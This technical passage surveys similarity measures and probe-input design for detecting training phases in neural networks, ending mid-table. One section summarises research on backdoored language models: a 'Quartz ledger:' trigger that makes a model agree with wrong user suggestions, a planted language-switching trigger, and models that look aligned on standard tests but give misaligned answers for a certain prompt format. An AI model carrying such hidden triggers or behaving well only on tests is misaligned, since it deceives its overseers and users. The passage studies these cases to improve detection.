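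When one multiplies XXᵀ and YYᵀ entry by entry, the off-diagonal products cancel on average and the n diagonal products contribute about p² each. The squared length of either table is about n·p² from the diagonal plus n²·p from everything else. So

CKA ≈ n·p² / (n·p² + n²·p) = p / (p + n).

For representations that have nothing in common, biased CKA is about p/(p + n), where p is the number of neurons in each representation and n is the number of inputs. With 768 neurons, this is 0.88 for 100 inputs, 0.43 for 1,000 and 0.07 for 10,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula that reduces to p/(p + n + 1) for equal widths, but the added 1 makes almost no difference here.

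These are the dimensions of McEntire's GPT-2 experiment, if each sentence contributes one hidden state. Replacing the raw cosine with standard CKA would fix the centring problem, but most scores could then fall between 0.88 and 1. A model twice as wide would have a floor of 0.94, so a threshold set for one model would not suit the other. Real activations are correlated, which lowers the floor. In that case, p in the formula becomes the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions. With 20 effective dimensions and 100 inputs, the floor is 0.17.

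All the inflation in the derivation comes from the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself. Debiased CKA leaves these entries out and corrects for the effect of centring on a finite sample. Its scores range from −1 to 1 and are close to 0 for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues tested both versions by comparing a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 features. Standard CKA rose with the number of features, while debiased CKA stayed near 0.

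They also recommend shuffling the inputs in one of the tables so that its rows no longer match the other's, a check that requires no theory. With real brain recordings, standard CKA barely fell after shuffling, so most of the original score did not depend on the individual images. The same check works on checkpoints. Averaging over batches, as Sharon and Dar did, does not replace debiasing, because each batch score has the floor for 512 inputs and so does the average.

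### One input can outweigh all the others

Davari and colleagues, whose work Murphy and colleagues summarise, found that CKA is sensitive to shifts of a subset of the inputs, and that deliberate manipulation can change its value without changing how the network behaves. Moving a single input can be enough. Put 50 inputs of one class at (−1, 0) and 50 of another at (1, 0), then move one input of the second class to (1, t). The first coordinate still separates the classes perfectly, and a readout that uses only this coordinate gives the same answers as before. CKA between the original and the altered arrangement falls as t grows:

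| Distance moved, t | 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

CKA multiplies dot products together, so the moved input's contribution to the table's squared length grows with the fourth power of its distance. The raw cosine of the joined fingerprint also falls, to 0.10 at t = 100. But averaging the 100 inputs' separate cosines gives 0.99, because each input has equal weight in the average.

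*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar weakness when part of the data is shifted without making the classes harder to separate. CKA fell as the shift grew, while a measure that uses functional maps between the two spaces stayed steady. The shift does change the geometry, so whether a low score is an error depends on whether one wants to detect changes in geometry or in classification. For phase detection, the main worry is that one odd input could determine the phase label for the whole network.

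### Why large directions dominate CKA

Even without outliers, CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which representations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the formula as a sum over pairs of principal directions, with each pair weighted by the product of its two variances. If you compare a representation with itself, a direction with a tenth of another's variance therefore gets a hundredth of its weight.

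Suppose one direction carries half the variance and 50 others carry 1% each. Training leaves the large direction alone and replaces the patterns in all 50 small ones with unrelated patterns. Half of the variance is now new, but

CKA = 0.5² / (0.5² + 50 × 0.01²) = 0.25 / 0.255 = 0.98.

The cosine of the Procrustes angle for the same change is 0.5, because Procrustes weights directions by variance and not by its square.

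*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency by adjusting random data until it scored highly against a reference dataset. The largest direction of the reference appeared first under every measure tested. A smaller direction appeared much earlier when optimising angular Procrustes than when optimising CKA. CKA could be close to its maximum while the optimised data still lacked information about the task. In joint tests on one dataset, high Procrustes similarity guaranteed high CKA, but not the reverse.

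One reason to favour high-variance directions is that networks with different random starts mostly share them, as Kornblith and colleagues found. In their test, CKA matched corresponding layers of such networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for mean CCA correlation. However, the test compared finished networks. Detecting a new phase means noticing when something starts to change, and a new ability may well begin in a direction with little variance.

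Variance can also make networks with the same abilities look different. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating neurons can push CKA towards zero between representations that support the same function. For example, suppose two networks represent the same two unrelated features, which have equal variance. One network has ten neurons for the first feature and one for the second, and the other network has the reverse. A linear readout can recover both features from either network, but their CKA is only 20/101, or about 0.20.

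*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have low CKA with each other. Training reduced the score, but the models' outputs remained very similar.

### A run that is stable by one measure and drifting by another

In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 image-classification tasks in sequence. In the main condition, the networks also rehearsed stored examples from earlier tasks, which kept accuracy on those tasks high. After each task, Si and Qin ran the same held-out images from the first task through the networks and compared the representations.

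In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA between adjacent checkpoints was 0.87–0.97, and after 19 further tasks it was still 0.68–0.80. The activation vectors of individual images drifted much more over the same gaps. Si and Qin conclude that much of the drift is consistent with transformations, such as rotations, that roughly preserve how the images relate to one another.

With a threshold of 0.85, a CKA detector would, on average, have labelled each of these steps stable, while a detector that compared the vectors directly would have been much more likely to report a transition. Both would have described the same network correctly. Which layers change fastest also depends on the measure. The activation vectors drifted faster in later stages than in earlier ones, but CKA between adjacent checkpoints was lowest in the first stage, at about 0.64, and varied widely there between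 networks.

Si and Qin give the standard formula for CKA, so having too few inputs may have raised their scores. That probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the first stage has the most activations per image and still scored lowest.

Averaging activations before comparing them also affects the result. Si and Qin compared checkpoints of recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps, using either each unit's average activity or its full time course. Between the most distant checkpoints, the correlation was about 0.63 for the averages and 0.43 for the time courses. In a language model, one can likewise average a sentence's hidden states over its tokens or keep them separate, and averaging is likely to make training look more stable.

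Stable representations were not always a good sign in these experiments. When Si and Qin penalized changes to the first task's representations, accuracy on that task stayed almost the same, but the networks learned new tasks less well.

### Comparing rank order

Some recent measures use only the order of distances, not their sizes. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) defines two. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the share of input triplets (a, b, c) for which a is closer to b than to c in both representations or in neither. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) does the same with four inputs, comparing the distance between a and b with the distance between c and d.

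Unrelated representations agree about half the time by chance, so both indices have a baseline of 0.5 regardless of the numbers of inputs and neurons (provided ties are rare). Outliers have limited influence. If 2% of 1,000 inputs move arbitrarily far, about 94% of triplets contain none of them (0.98³), so TSI cannot fall below 0.94 when the rest are unchanged. In tests by Soares and colleagues, CKA dropped almost to zero under the same disturbance. Sampling triplets also reduces computation. By their bound, 18,445 random triplets are enough to estimate TSI to within 0.01 with 95% probability, however many inputs there are.

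The drawback is that large changes can leave the order intact. In an example from Soares and colleagues, two pairs of points lie far from each other, and the gap within one pair shrinks from 2 to 1. Each point's neighbours keep their ranking, so TSI stays at 1, while QSI drops to one third. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note that stretching all distances unevenly can lower CKA without changing the order of the distances. They argue that several studies disagreed about whether AI models converge on similar representations because some used stricter measures than others.

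Soares and colleagues also tracked a vision transformer through training by comparing each checkpoint with the final one. Both indices began near 0.5 and rose steadily to 1. This is encouraging, but the comparison only tests convergence towards a known endpoint. They did not compare consecutive checkpoints or try to locate phases, so it is unclear how well rank order would detect a transition.

### Matching the measure to the question

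For weight prediction, the best starting point is a centred cosine between consecutive checkpoints, computed for each input and then averaged. It detects rotations, which involve real movement of the weights, and limits the effect of outliers. It ignores changes in scale, so the length of the centred table is worth recording too.

Debiased CKA is suited to testing whether a network has reorganised how it relates inputs to one another. Angular Procrustes is better if the change might begin in low-variance directions, and adding up movement over a training run requires an angular measure. TSI and QSI are useful when a few inputs produce extreme activations or when the models differ in width. Checking whether training has returned to an earlier state requires the full matrix of comparisons between checkpoints, whichever measure is used.

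Checking whether a network's answers have stayed the same requires comparing its outputs, because none of these measures can establish it. The measures also share no natural cut-off for "similar". Cloos and colleagues found that a good angular Procrustes score was above 0.5 on one dataset and above 0.8 on another.

Once the representations are saved, computing a second measure takes little extra work, and comparing the two can help identify what changed. If the centred cosine falls while debiased CKA stays high, the representations have probably rotated. If both fall, probably either the network has changed how it arranges the inputs or a few outliers have moved. A per-input comparison would show whether outliers are responsible.

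## Choosing the probe inputs

A similarity score between two checkpoints depends on the inputs as well as on the model. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines representational similarity as a comparison of the activations that a fixed set of inputs produces. A high score therefore doesn't show that the checkpoints are similar on other inputs.

### The case for a fixed set

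Both checkpoints in a comparison must receive the same inputs, but the next comparison can reuse those inputs or use new ones. McEntire uses the same 100 sentences throughout, so any change in s must come from the model. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, argue similarly for random projections that they draw once and never train. If such a projection captures more information about a task as training continues, the representation must have changed. They add that this change is relative to the fixed projection, and the same limit applies to fixed sentences.

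A fixed set also makes the curve less noisy. Suppose the cosines of individual inputs have a standard deviation of 0.05. The average over 100 inputs then has a standard error of 0.005. If each score uses a new sample, the difference between two consecutive scores has a standard error of 0.007. If both scores use the same inputs, and an input's cosine correlates at 0.9 from one comparison to the next, that standard error falls to 0.002. A real drop of 0.01 would stand out with the fixed set but not with new samples.

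Even when the text or images are fixed, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, has to be turned off. If batch normalisation, which rescales activations using batch statistics, is in training mode, an input's representation depends on the rest of its batch, so the batches have to stay the same as well. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, used this mode when they followed image networks over time, because the statistics stored for use after training fit poorly before a network has converged.

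### Changes that no probe meets

If a change affects a share q of all inputs, a random set of n probes misses it entirely with probability (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Share of inputs affected | 100 probes | 1,000 probes | 10,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a change affects a fraction q of inputs, about 3/q probes are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one affected input. That is 300 probes for a change that affects 1% of inputs and 3,000 for one that affects 0.1%. If the probes include no affected inputs, the change can be detected only when another measurement, such as a test of a particular skill, changes while the similarity s stays flat.

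Larger random samples do not help if the affected inputs almost never occur in ordinary text. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small language model learns to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But some of its training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and these train it to agree with the user. The finished model follows the wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase appears. Without the phrase, its accuracy stays at about 0.88, the same as before. Testing ordinary questions would not uncover the phrase, although the fine-tuned weights do reveal it, as the title indicates.

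Such a change can also happen in pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger of nine Latin tokens that switches the output from English to French. A trigger can also be the format a prompt asks for. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code. These models could appear aligned on standard test questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt asked for Python strings, a format that resembled the code in their training data.

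These three works show that a model's behaviour can change without the change appearing on ordinary inputs. The representations of those inputs may still change, since all inputs pass through the same weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that specialised training does leave traces in the activations. The table above may therefore be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the representations of unaffected inputs don't change at all. But a detector that reduces all the activations to one cosine could easily miss a small trace.

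The best remedy is to include inputs that resemble whatever the model is currently training on. For a model being fine-tuned on code, the probes would include code-like prompts and ordinary questions formatted like code. For unknown triggers, one can search for inputs instead of sampling them. *Lie Detector* (2025) constructs inputs that make the representations of two models differ as much as possible, as measured by CKA, to recover a hidden trigger. The same search could run on two checkpoints, but it would take many forward and backward passes, which gives up the main advantage of representation similarity, its low compute. For almost any two checkpoints, the search would also find some input on which they differ, so one would need to know how large a difference it finds when nothing important has happened.

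### Changes that the average hides

A probe set that includes an affected input can still miss the change, because the other inputs can outweigh it. If one of 100 equally long vectors turns at right angles to its old direction and the other 99 stay the same, the joined cosine is 99/100 = 0.99. With a threshold of 0.85, at least 16 of the 100 vectors would have to turn this way before the label changed.

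Adding random probes doesn't fix this. If similarity falls to zero for 1% of inputs and the rest don't change, the expected score is 0.99 whether there are 100 probes or 100,000. CKA dilutes the change almost as much. With 100 probes, each input is in 99 of the 4,950 pairs. If all pairs count equally and the similarities in one input's 99 pairs become unrelated to their earlier values, debiased CKA falls to about 0.98.

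Recording each input's cosine as well as the average solves this problem. In the example, 99 of the values are 1 and one is 0, so the input that changed is easy to see. The lowest value is a poor summary because it depends on a single noisy input and tends to fall as the probe set grows. Counting the inputs that have dropped well below their own recent scores is more reliable, since some inputs always move more than others. A stretch of training without known events can show how many such drops to expect by chance. These checks take almost no computation once the fingerprints exist.

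### Which tokens and sentences count most

The cosine between two concatenated fingerprints is a weighted sum of the cosines between their corresponding pieces. Each piece's weight is proportional to the product of its norms at the two checkpoints, so some inputs can count far more than others.

If the fingerprint contains a vector for every token, a 40-token sentence has about eight times the weight of a five-token one. Padding can distort the score more. If the software pads every sentence to 64 positions and the average sentence has 16 tokens, padding makes up three quarters of the fingerprint. If the padding vectors don't change while the real tokens have a cosine of 0.6, the joined score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90. A suspiciously smooth curve that changes with the padding length is a sign of this error.

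*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) runs each sequence through the model separately to avoid padding, but then stacks the vectors of all token positions, so long sequences still count more. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, average the hidden states over all tokens except padding and special markers to get one vector per sentence. The alternative is to keep only the last token's vector, but *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that these vectors were unstable in some models, while averaging or taking the maximum gave stable results across models. However, averaging may hide changes within a sentence, much as average activity hid part of the drift in Si and Qin's recurrent networks.

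Very large activations are also a problem, because one token vector of length 100 among 999 of length 1 carries 91% of the weight. Scaling every vector to length 1 before joining them, which amounts to averaging the separate cosines, removes this imbalance but doesn't help when a few neurons dominate every vector. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) normalises the vectors and also caps extreme feature values at a level based on the 0.95 quantile. For a series of checkpoints, it would be safer to set the cap once, because recomputing it at each checkpoint adds its own changes to the similarity scores.

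### A few inputs that create the pattern

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found that a small group of inputs can produce most of the structure in a similarity matrix. They compared layers within a network, not checkpoints, and studied networks that were large relative to their training data. In such networks, many consecutive layers are nearly identical by CKA, which appears as a bright block in the matrix. Most test images had small projections on the main direction of variation in these layers, but a few had projections orders of magnitude larger. These dominant images looked alike within a given network. They had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed.

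Leaving out the 10% most dominant images removed the block in all three ResNet-164 runs that Nguyen and colleagues examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. They also filled images with a single colour taken from the corner of a dominant image, and these activated the layers even more strongly than the originals.

The main concern for a phase detector is that the dominant images changed during training. In a ResNet-110 trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data), the block was partly visible after the first epoch and looked much the same from epoch 20 on. Over the same period, the dominant images kept changing, and the representations differed considerably from their final state, especially in the first half of training. When Nguyen and colleagues followed an image that was dominant at the end, its projection collapsed at exactly the epochs when the representations departed from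 the final ones. A drop in similarity between checkpoints could therefore mean that a few different inputs have become dominant, while the representations of the rest have changed little.

To check for this, one can compute the share of variance along the main direction and plot each input's projection on it. A large share, with a few projections far from the others, suggests that those few inputs dominate the similarity. One can then recompute the similarity without the top 1% of inputs, and again without the top 10%, leaving out any input that dominates at either checkpoint. If a transition disappears, it was a real change for the removed inputs but not in how the network treats inputs in general. Scaling vectors to equal length does not fully replace this test. Nguyen and colleagues found that CKA with a cosine kernel, which ignores length, was still sensitive to dominant images, probably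 because the vectors for these images also point in similar directions.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test language models, and the result may matter less for them because they usually train on much more varied data. The check needs no further forward passes, so there is little reason to skip it.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two photographs of blue sky are similar before any network processes them, and they usually remain similar in a network's first layers, whether or not it has been trained. Measures such as CKA compare how two networks arrange the same inputs, so this similarity between inputs raises the score. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect on the first layer of ResNet-18 in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two scrambled copies of a trained network by adding large random noise to every weight.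 CKA was 0.99 between the two scrambled copies, but only 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on other images.

Their correction starts with a table K⁰ of the similarities between the raw inputs. From each network's own table K they subtract the part that K⁰ predicts,

dK = K − α · K⁰,

where α is the value that makes the remainder as small as possible. They then compute CKA from the two remainders, after a technical step that turns these back into valid similarity tables. The scrambled networks now scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the order one would expect.

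This demonstration used only 20 images and a version of CKA without debiasing, so part of the 0.99 may reflect the small sample. Cui and colleagues ran a larger and more convincing test, using the CIFAR-10 test images to check how often each measure could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected measure identified every trained pair. Ordinary CKA identified either none or 28%, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block on, both measures nearly always failed. The correction is therefore mostly useful in early layers, but McEntire's detector uses the last layer.

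Within a single training run the inputs are the same at every checkpoint, so this effect is more likely to hide transitions than to create false ones. If a probe set is half code and half English prose, almost any network will separate the two halves, and the difference between them may well account for half the variance. As in the earlier example with one large direction, CKA can then stay at about 0.98 even when training rearranges everything within each half. Computing the score separately for code and prose removes the problem. Raw cosine compares each input only with itself across checkpoints, so similarity between inputs does not inflate it in this way.

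The correction also matters when comparing scores across kinds of input. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences and tested whether it moved further from its starting point when the new language was less like English. The scores' rank correlation with the language's similarity to English was −0.36 for ordinary CKA and 0.92 for the corrected version. A lower score for Russian probes than for English probes therefore need not mean that the model changed more on Russian. Comparing each group's score with its own earlier scores is safer.

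### Fine distinctions need closely related inputs

Randomly chosen sentences differ mostly in topic, so they largely test whether topics stay in the same positions relative to each other. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between inputs in one model with those in another. The average correlation was 0.48 across 150 varied sentences. It was 0.33 within groups of 50 sentences that shared a grammatical form but had different content. Within groups of paraphrases it was 0.50, so closely related inputs do not always give lower scores.

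The difference was larger when Wu and Khosla defined closeness by the models' own distances. On ordinary web text, the correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of inputs but only about 0.10 for nearest neighbours alone, so two models can have similar overall geometry even when a sentence's nearest neighbours differ between them.

With few probes, even the nearest neighbours are far apart. Koepke and colleagues measured the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common. It was 0.135 in a collection of 1,024 captioned images and 0.008 in one of 15 million. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much closer and so make a stricter test. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection.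 Both points imply that 100 unrelated sentences can reveal only coarse reorganisation. Adding paraphrases and sentences that differ by one word would allow finer tests without millions of probes.

Input quality also matters, at least when the two models receive different descriptions of the same thing. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that language models' similarity to vision models still increased with capability, provided the captions were clean and informative. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats a caption as a noisy measurement of a scene and splits CKA into the agreement between the models and the reliability of the measurements. In phase detection, two checkpoints of one model receive identical text, so this source of noise is absent.

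### Whether another probe set would agree

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether two models' similarity on one dataset predicts their similarity on another. They used 64 vision models and 23 image datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to satellite and medical images. For each dataset, they computed linear CKA between every pair of models, which gives 2,016 scores. They then correlated the scores between every pair of datasets.

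Scores on one dataset had an average correlation of 0.756 with scores on another, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so one dataset's scores account on average for a little under 60% of the variation in another's. Scores varied most between datasets for pairs of models with middling similarity, and least for pairs at either extreme. Some datasets, notably photographs of aircraft and two sets of medical images, gave results unlike those from almost any other.

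This is reasonably good agreement about which models resemble each other, but a method that relies on thresholds also needs the scores to stay at similar levels. A correlation doesn't measure that, and the levels changed a good deal. Some supervised models were very similar on pictures of pets but much less similar on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 varied classes. A threshold of 0.9 chosen on one probe set could therefore mean something quite different on another.

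How much the dataset mattered depended mainly on the models' training objective. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, had the most consistent similarities across datasets. Consistency was lowest between models that learn to predict labels and models that learn to match images with text. Architecture had little influence, and model size had somewhat more, but less than the objective. Since these properties often go together, Ciernik and colleagues repeated the analysis with six reference models, one convolutional and one transformer for each objective, and found the same pattern.

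They suggest that labels and captions push a network towards particular categories, producing features that transfer poorly to images outside those categories. Self-supervised networks have no such categories to fit. They also mention that the layer they recorded in self-supervised models may lie further from the training task. Recording several layers could distinguish the two explanations.

All 64 models had finished training, so the study didn't test whether two probe sets would place a transition at the same step of one run. Language models learn to predict the next token without human labels, which might make them some of the more consistent models, but that is a guess based on vision models. There is some evidence that the choice of probes matters for language models. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*,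 computed CKA for 276 pairings of 23 language models on four sets of text. The scores from Wikipedia text and from school mathematics problems agreed relatively poorly. Computing s on two such sets throughout a run and comparing the curves would show how much the phase labels depend on the probes.

### Probes that the model has trained on

Ciernik and colleagues noticed that ImageNet-1k gave somewhat unusual results, particularly compared with two sets of small images. Its similarity scores were also the least useful for predicting how much two models would differ in performance. One reason they consider is that some of the models had trained on ImageNet and may have learned features that work only there. They did not test this explanation, but the same problem could arise with any fixed set of probe inputs.

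A model can memorise text from its training data, particularly if it sees the text many times. If the probes come from that data, their representations can reflect memorisation as well as general learning. The representations may also jump whenever a probe appears in a recent batch, causing the detector to report a transition that does not occur on unseen text. A lasting gap between the scores on the probes and those on new text of the same kind is a sign of memorisation.

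The simplest protection is to set the probes aside before training and search the training data for exact and near copies. This matters most for public collections such as WikiText, because other websites reproduce the same articles. Duplicates within the probe set are also worth removing. Koepke and colleagues removed them from their larger collections because near-identical items inflate the overlap between neighbours. If the training data is secret, newly written sentences are safer than public ones. One can also measure memorisation by adding a separate group of sentences that the model is known to train on.

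### A workable design

A practical probe set for a language model could have 1,000 fixed inputs, called the anchor set, in ten groups of 100. The groups might cover encyclopedia text, dialogue, code, mathematics and several languages, with one group of closely related sentences and another that imitates the current training data. The anchor set requires 1,000 forward passes per checkpoint, ten times as many as in McEntire's design. Storing a 768-number vector for each input takes about 3 megabytes per layer, compared with about 500 megabytes for the weights of GPT-2.

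A fresh sample of 1,000 held-out inputs at every checkpoint tests whether the anchors are still representative. It requires twice as many passes as the anchors, because the previous checkpoint has to be reloaded to process the new inputs too. A run with 40 checkpoints also has to keep about 40,000 inputs out of training. Adding the fresh sample reduces the chance of missing a change that affects 0.1% of inputs from 37% with the anchors alone to 14%, if the anchors are also a random sample. Comparing the current representations of the fresh inputs with those from an older checkpoint, as well as the previous one, gives more chances to find a lasting change, because consecutive comparisons can detect it only in the interval in which it happens.

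How much computation 3,000 forward passes per checkpoint add, relative to training, depends on the batch size and how often checkpoints are compared. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on one sequence takes about as much as three forward passes. If the probes are as long as the training sequences and checkpoints are 50 steps apart, the probes add about 4% to the computation with batches of 512 sequences. With batches of eight, they would take two and a half times as much computation as training, so one would have to use fewer probes or compare checkpoints less often.

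Reporting the lowest group score alongside the overall one reduces dilution. If the cosine falls to 0 for 20 of the 100 code inputs and nothing else changes, the overall cosine is 0.98 but the code group's is 0.80. This adds negligible computation, but it makes false alarms more likely, because the lowest of ten noisy scores tends to be low even when nothing has changed. If all ten groups have a true score of 0.97 and a standard error of 0.01, the lowest score will be about 0.955 on average. The lowest score therefore needs its own threshold. CKA is also inflated more in smaller groups, so the debiased version is necessary here. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) confirms that debiasing removes most of the false similarity between unrelated random representations.

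A bootstrap interval shows roughly how much the score depends on which inputs are used. Each bootstrap draw takes 1,000 inputs from the 1,000 anchors with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and the score is recomputed on that draw. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. Each draw should take whole sentences, since the tokens within a sentence are not independent. A test of whether the score has fallen since the last comparison should compute both scores on each draw and use the interval for their difference.

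Resampling the inputs takes a fraction of a second for averaged cosines, because the individual values are already available. CKA needs more computation, and drawing inputs with replacement means that some are compared with their own copies, which brings back the self-comparisons that debiasing removes. Drawing half the inputs without replacement avoids this, and the spread of the resulting scores roughly matches the uncertainty of the full-sample score without rescaling. Ciernik and colleagues checked their scores with 500 bootstrap samples of 10,000 images and found linear CKA stable at that size, while a version that emphasises close neighbours still varied slightly more with 30,000.

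An interval from resampling measures variation only in what was resampled. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports intervals from 1,000 resamples for averages over 91 pairs of models, so they measure variation between models, not between inputs. Resampling the inputs shows only how the score would vary across other inputs of the same kind. If no anchor contains a rare trigger, no resample will either, and the interval can be very narrow even though the score misses the change.

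## Turning a similarity curve into phase labels

A run with 40 checkpoints gives 39 similarities between consecutive checkpoints, and turning them into phase labels requires a rule for where one phase ends and the next begins. McEntire uses fixed thresholds. The main alternatives are change-point detection and hidden Markov models. With any rule, the curve depends on the learning rate and the checkpoint spacing, and either can create a boundary even when what the network is learning has not changed.

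### Thresholds and change points

A threshold can label a checkpoint as soon as training reaches it. But it treats each value separately, so noise makes the label flicker when the similarity is near the threshold. If the true similarity is 0.991, the threshold is 0.99 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.002, 31% of the values fall on the wrong side. Waiting for two values in a row beyond the threshold removes much of the flicker, but delays every label change by one checkpoint.

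Change-point detection instead considers the whole curve and chooses where to cut it. In the standard formulation, which van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, set out, the best cuts minimise

sum of the segments' costs + λ · (penalty on the number of cuts).

A common measure of error is the sum of squared distances between each value and its segment's average. For six values of 1 − s, in hundredths, of 5, 4, 5, 1, 2 and 1, the error is 18 without a cut. A cut after the third value lowers it to 1.3, and further cuts reduce it by at most 0.33 each on average. If each cut adds λ to the error, the lowest total therefore has one cut for any λ between about 0.33 and 16.7. Real curves are rarely this clear, and the number of phases then depends on λ.

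PELT, a popular algorithm, finds the best cuts exactly. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) explains that PELT saves time by discarding positions that can never be the last cut in an optimal solution. The usual version assumes that the level is constant between cuts, so it can split a gradual rise into several flat segments. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies a different kind of time series, subtracts a linear trend before running PELT and reports how the number of cuts varies with the penalty. Both precautions would also suit similarity curves.

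*The Ignition Index* (2026) applies PELT to 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, using a score based on how classifier accuracy changes from layer to layer. It finds a break at step 256 in Pythia-410M, where the average score rises from 40 to 66, but none in Pythia-1.4B. The phase-diagram study mentioned earlier did find an abrupt change in Pythia-1.4B, between steps 256 and 512, so detecting a break there may depend on the measurement or the method. The checkpoints are also sparse, with the ones nearest step 256 at steps 128 and 512. In addition, each segment had to contain at least three checkpoints.

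Cuts only divide the run into segments, so classifying a segment as stable requires another rule. The method also does not detect when a run returns to an earlier phase.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model can turn a similarity curve into phase labels. It treats the run as always being in one of K states that can't be observed directly. Each state has a typical range of measurements and a probability of moving to each of the other states by the next checkpoint. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach that later studies of training phases have followed, though it used statistics of the weights, not representation similarity.

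1. They trained the same network many times with different seeds, usually 40, and saved checkpoints.
2. For each checkpoint they computed 14 numbers, including the average size of the weights, their variance, and the mean and variance of the weight matrices' singular values.
3. They rescaled each number within each run to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, because the model is sensitive to scale.
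4. They fitted the model with the Baum-Welch algorithm. It alternates between estimating how likely each checkpoint is to belong to each state and re-estimating the states' averages, spreads and transition probabilities from those likelihoods.
5. They repeated the fit for different values of K and kept the one with the best score on the 20% of runs that they had held out.
6. They assigned every checkpoint to a state and drew a "training map", with an arrow for each move between states that occurred in at least one run.

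The transition probabilities make labels less likely to flicker between states. Suppose two states have average similarities of 0.97 and 0.99, a standard deviation of 0.005, and a 95% chance of continuing at each checkpoint. If one value in a long stretch near 0.99 is 0.979, a threshold halfway between the averages, at 0.98, would change the label. In the hidden Markov model, switching to the lower state and back requires two transitions with a probability of 5% each, which is 361 times less likely than staying in the higher state with a probability of 95% both times. The value is only 2.2 times more likely under the lower state, so the label doesn't change. A single value would have to fall below about 0.973 to change it. This example uses the values on both sides, so labels assigned during training would be less certain because later values are not yet available.

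The score in step 5 is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = −2 · log L + p · log n,

where L is the probability of the data under the fitted model, p is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of observations. Lower is better. An extra state always allows a closer fit to the data used for fitting, but it has to improve the fit by enough to pay for its parameters.

Using several measurements at once seems to reduce the number of states. When Hu and colleagues fitted the model to all 14 measurements, BIC selected 3 to 6 states, but it selected 5 to 15 when they used only the overall size of the weights. This may be partly because extra states add far fewer parameters when there is only one series. A consecutive-similarity curve is also a single series, so BIC might well select more than three states for it. A three-state model of one series has 14 parameters, which is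 a lot to estimate from 39 values, so one would fit it to several runs together.

To find out what the states mean, Hu and colleagues used the share of time each run spent in each state to predict how long that run would take to learn the task. On modular addition, these shares explained 98% of the variation between runs. All runs started in one state and ended in another, but some went directly, while others passed through one or two extra states and learned more slowly. Hu and colleagues call these optional, slower states detours. Adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches removed the detours, and the network then learned about 30 times faster. For an ordinary image classifier, every run followed the same path, and the time spent in each state explained only 9% of the variation.

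The method is limited by its assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* also reports that the method recovers phases less well when transitions overlap, even when it uses validation accuracy.

### Phases across seeds and data orders

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the method to 50 language-model runs, with ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes. They used five states throughout so that they could compare sizes, and this number was close to the best by BIC for each. The changes of state came at these steps, in thousands, with standard deviations across seeds:

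| Model size | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
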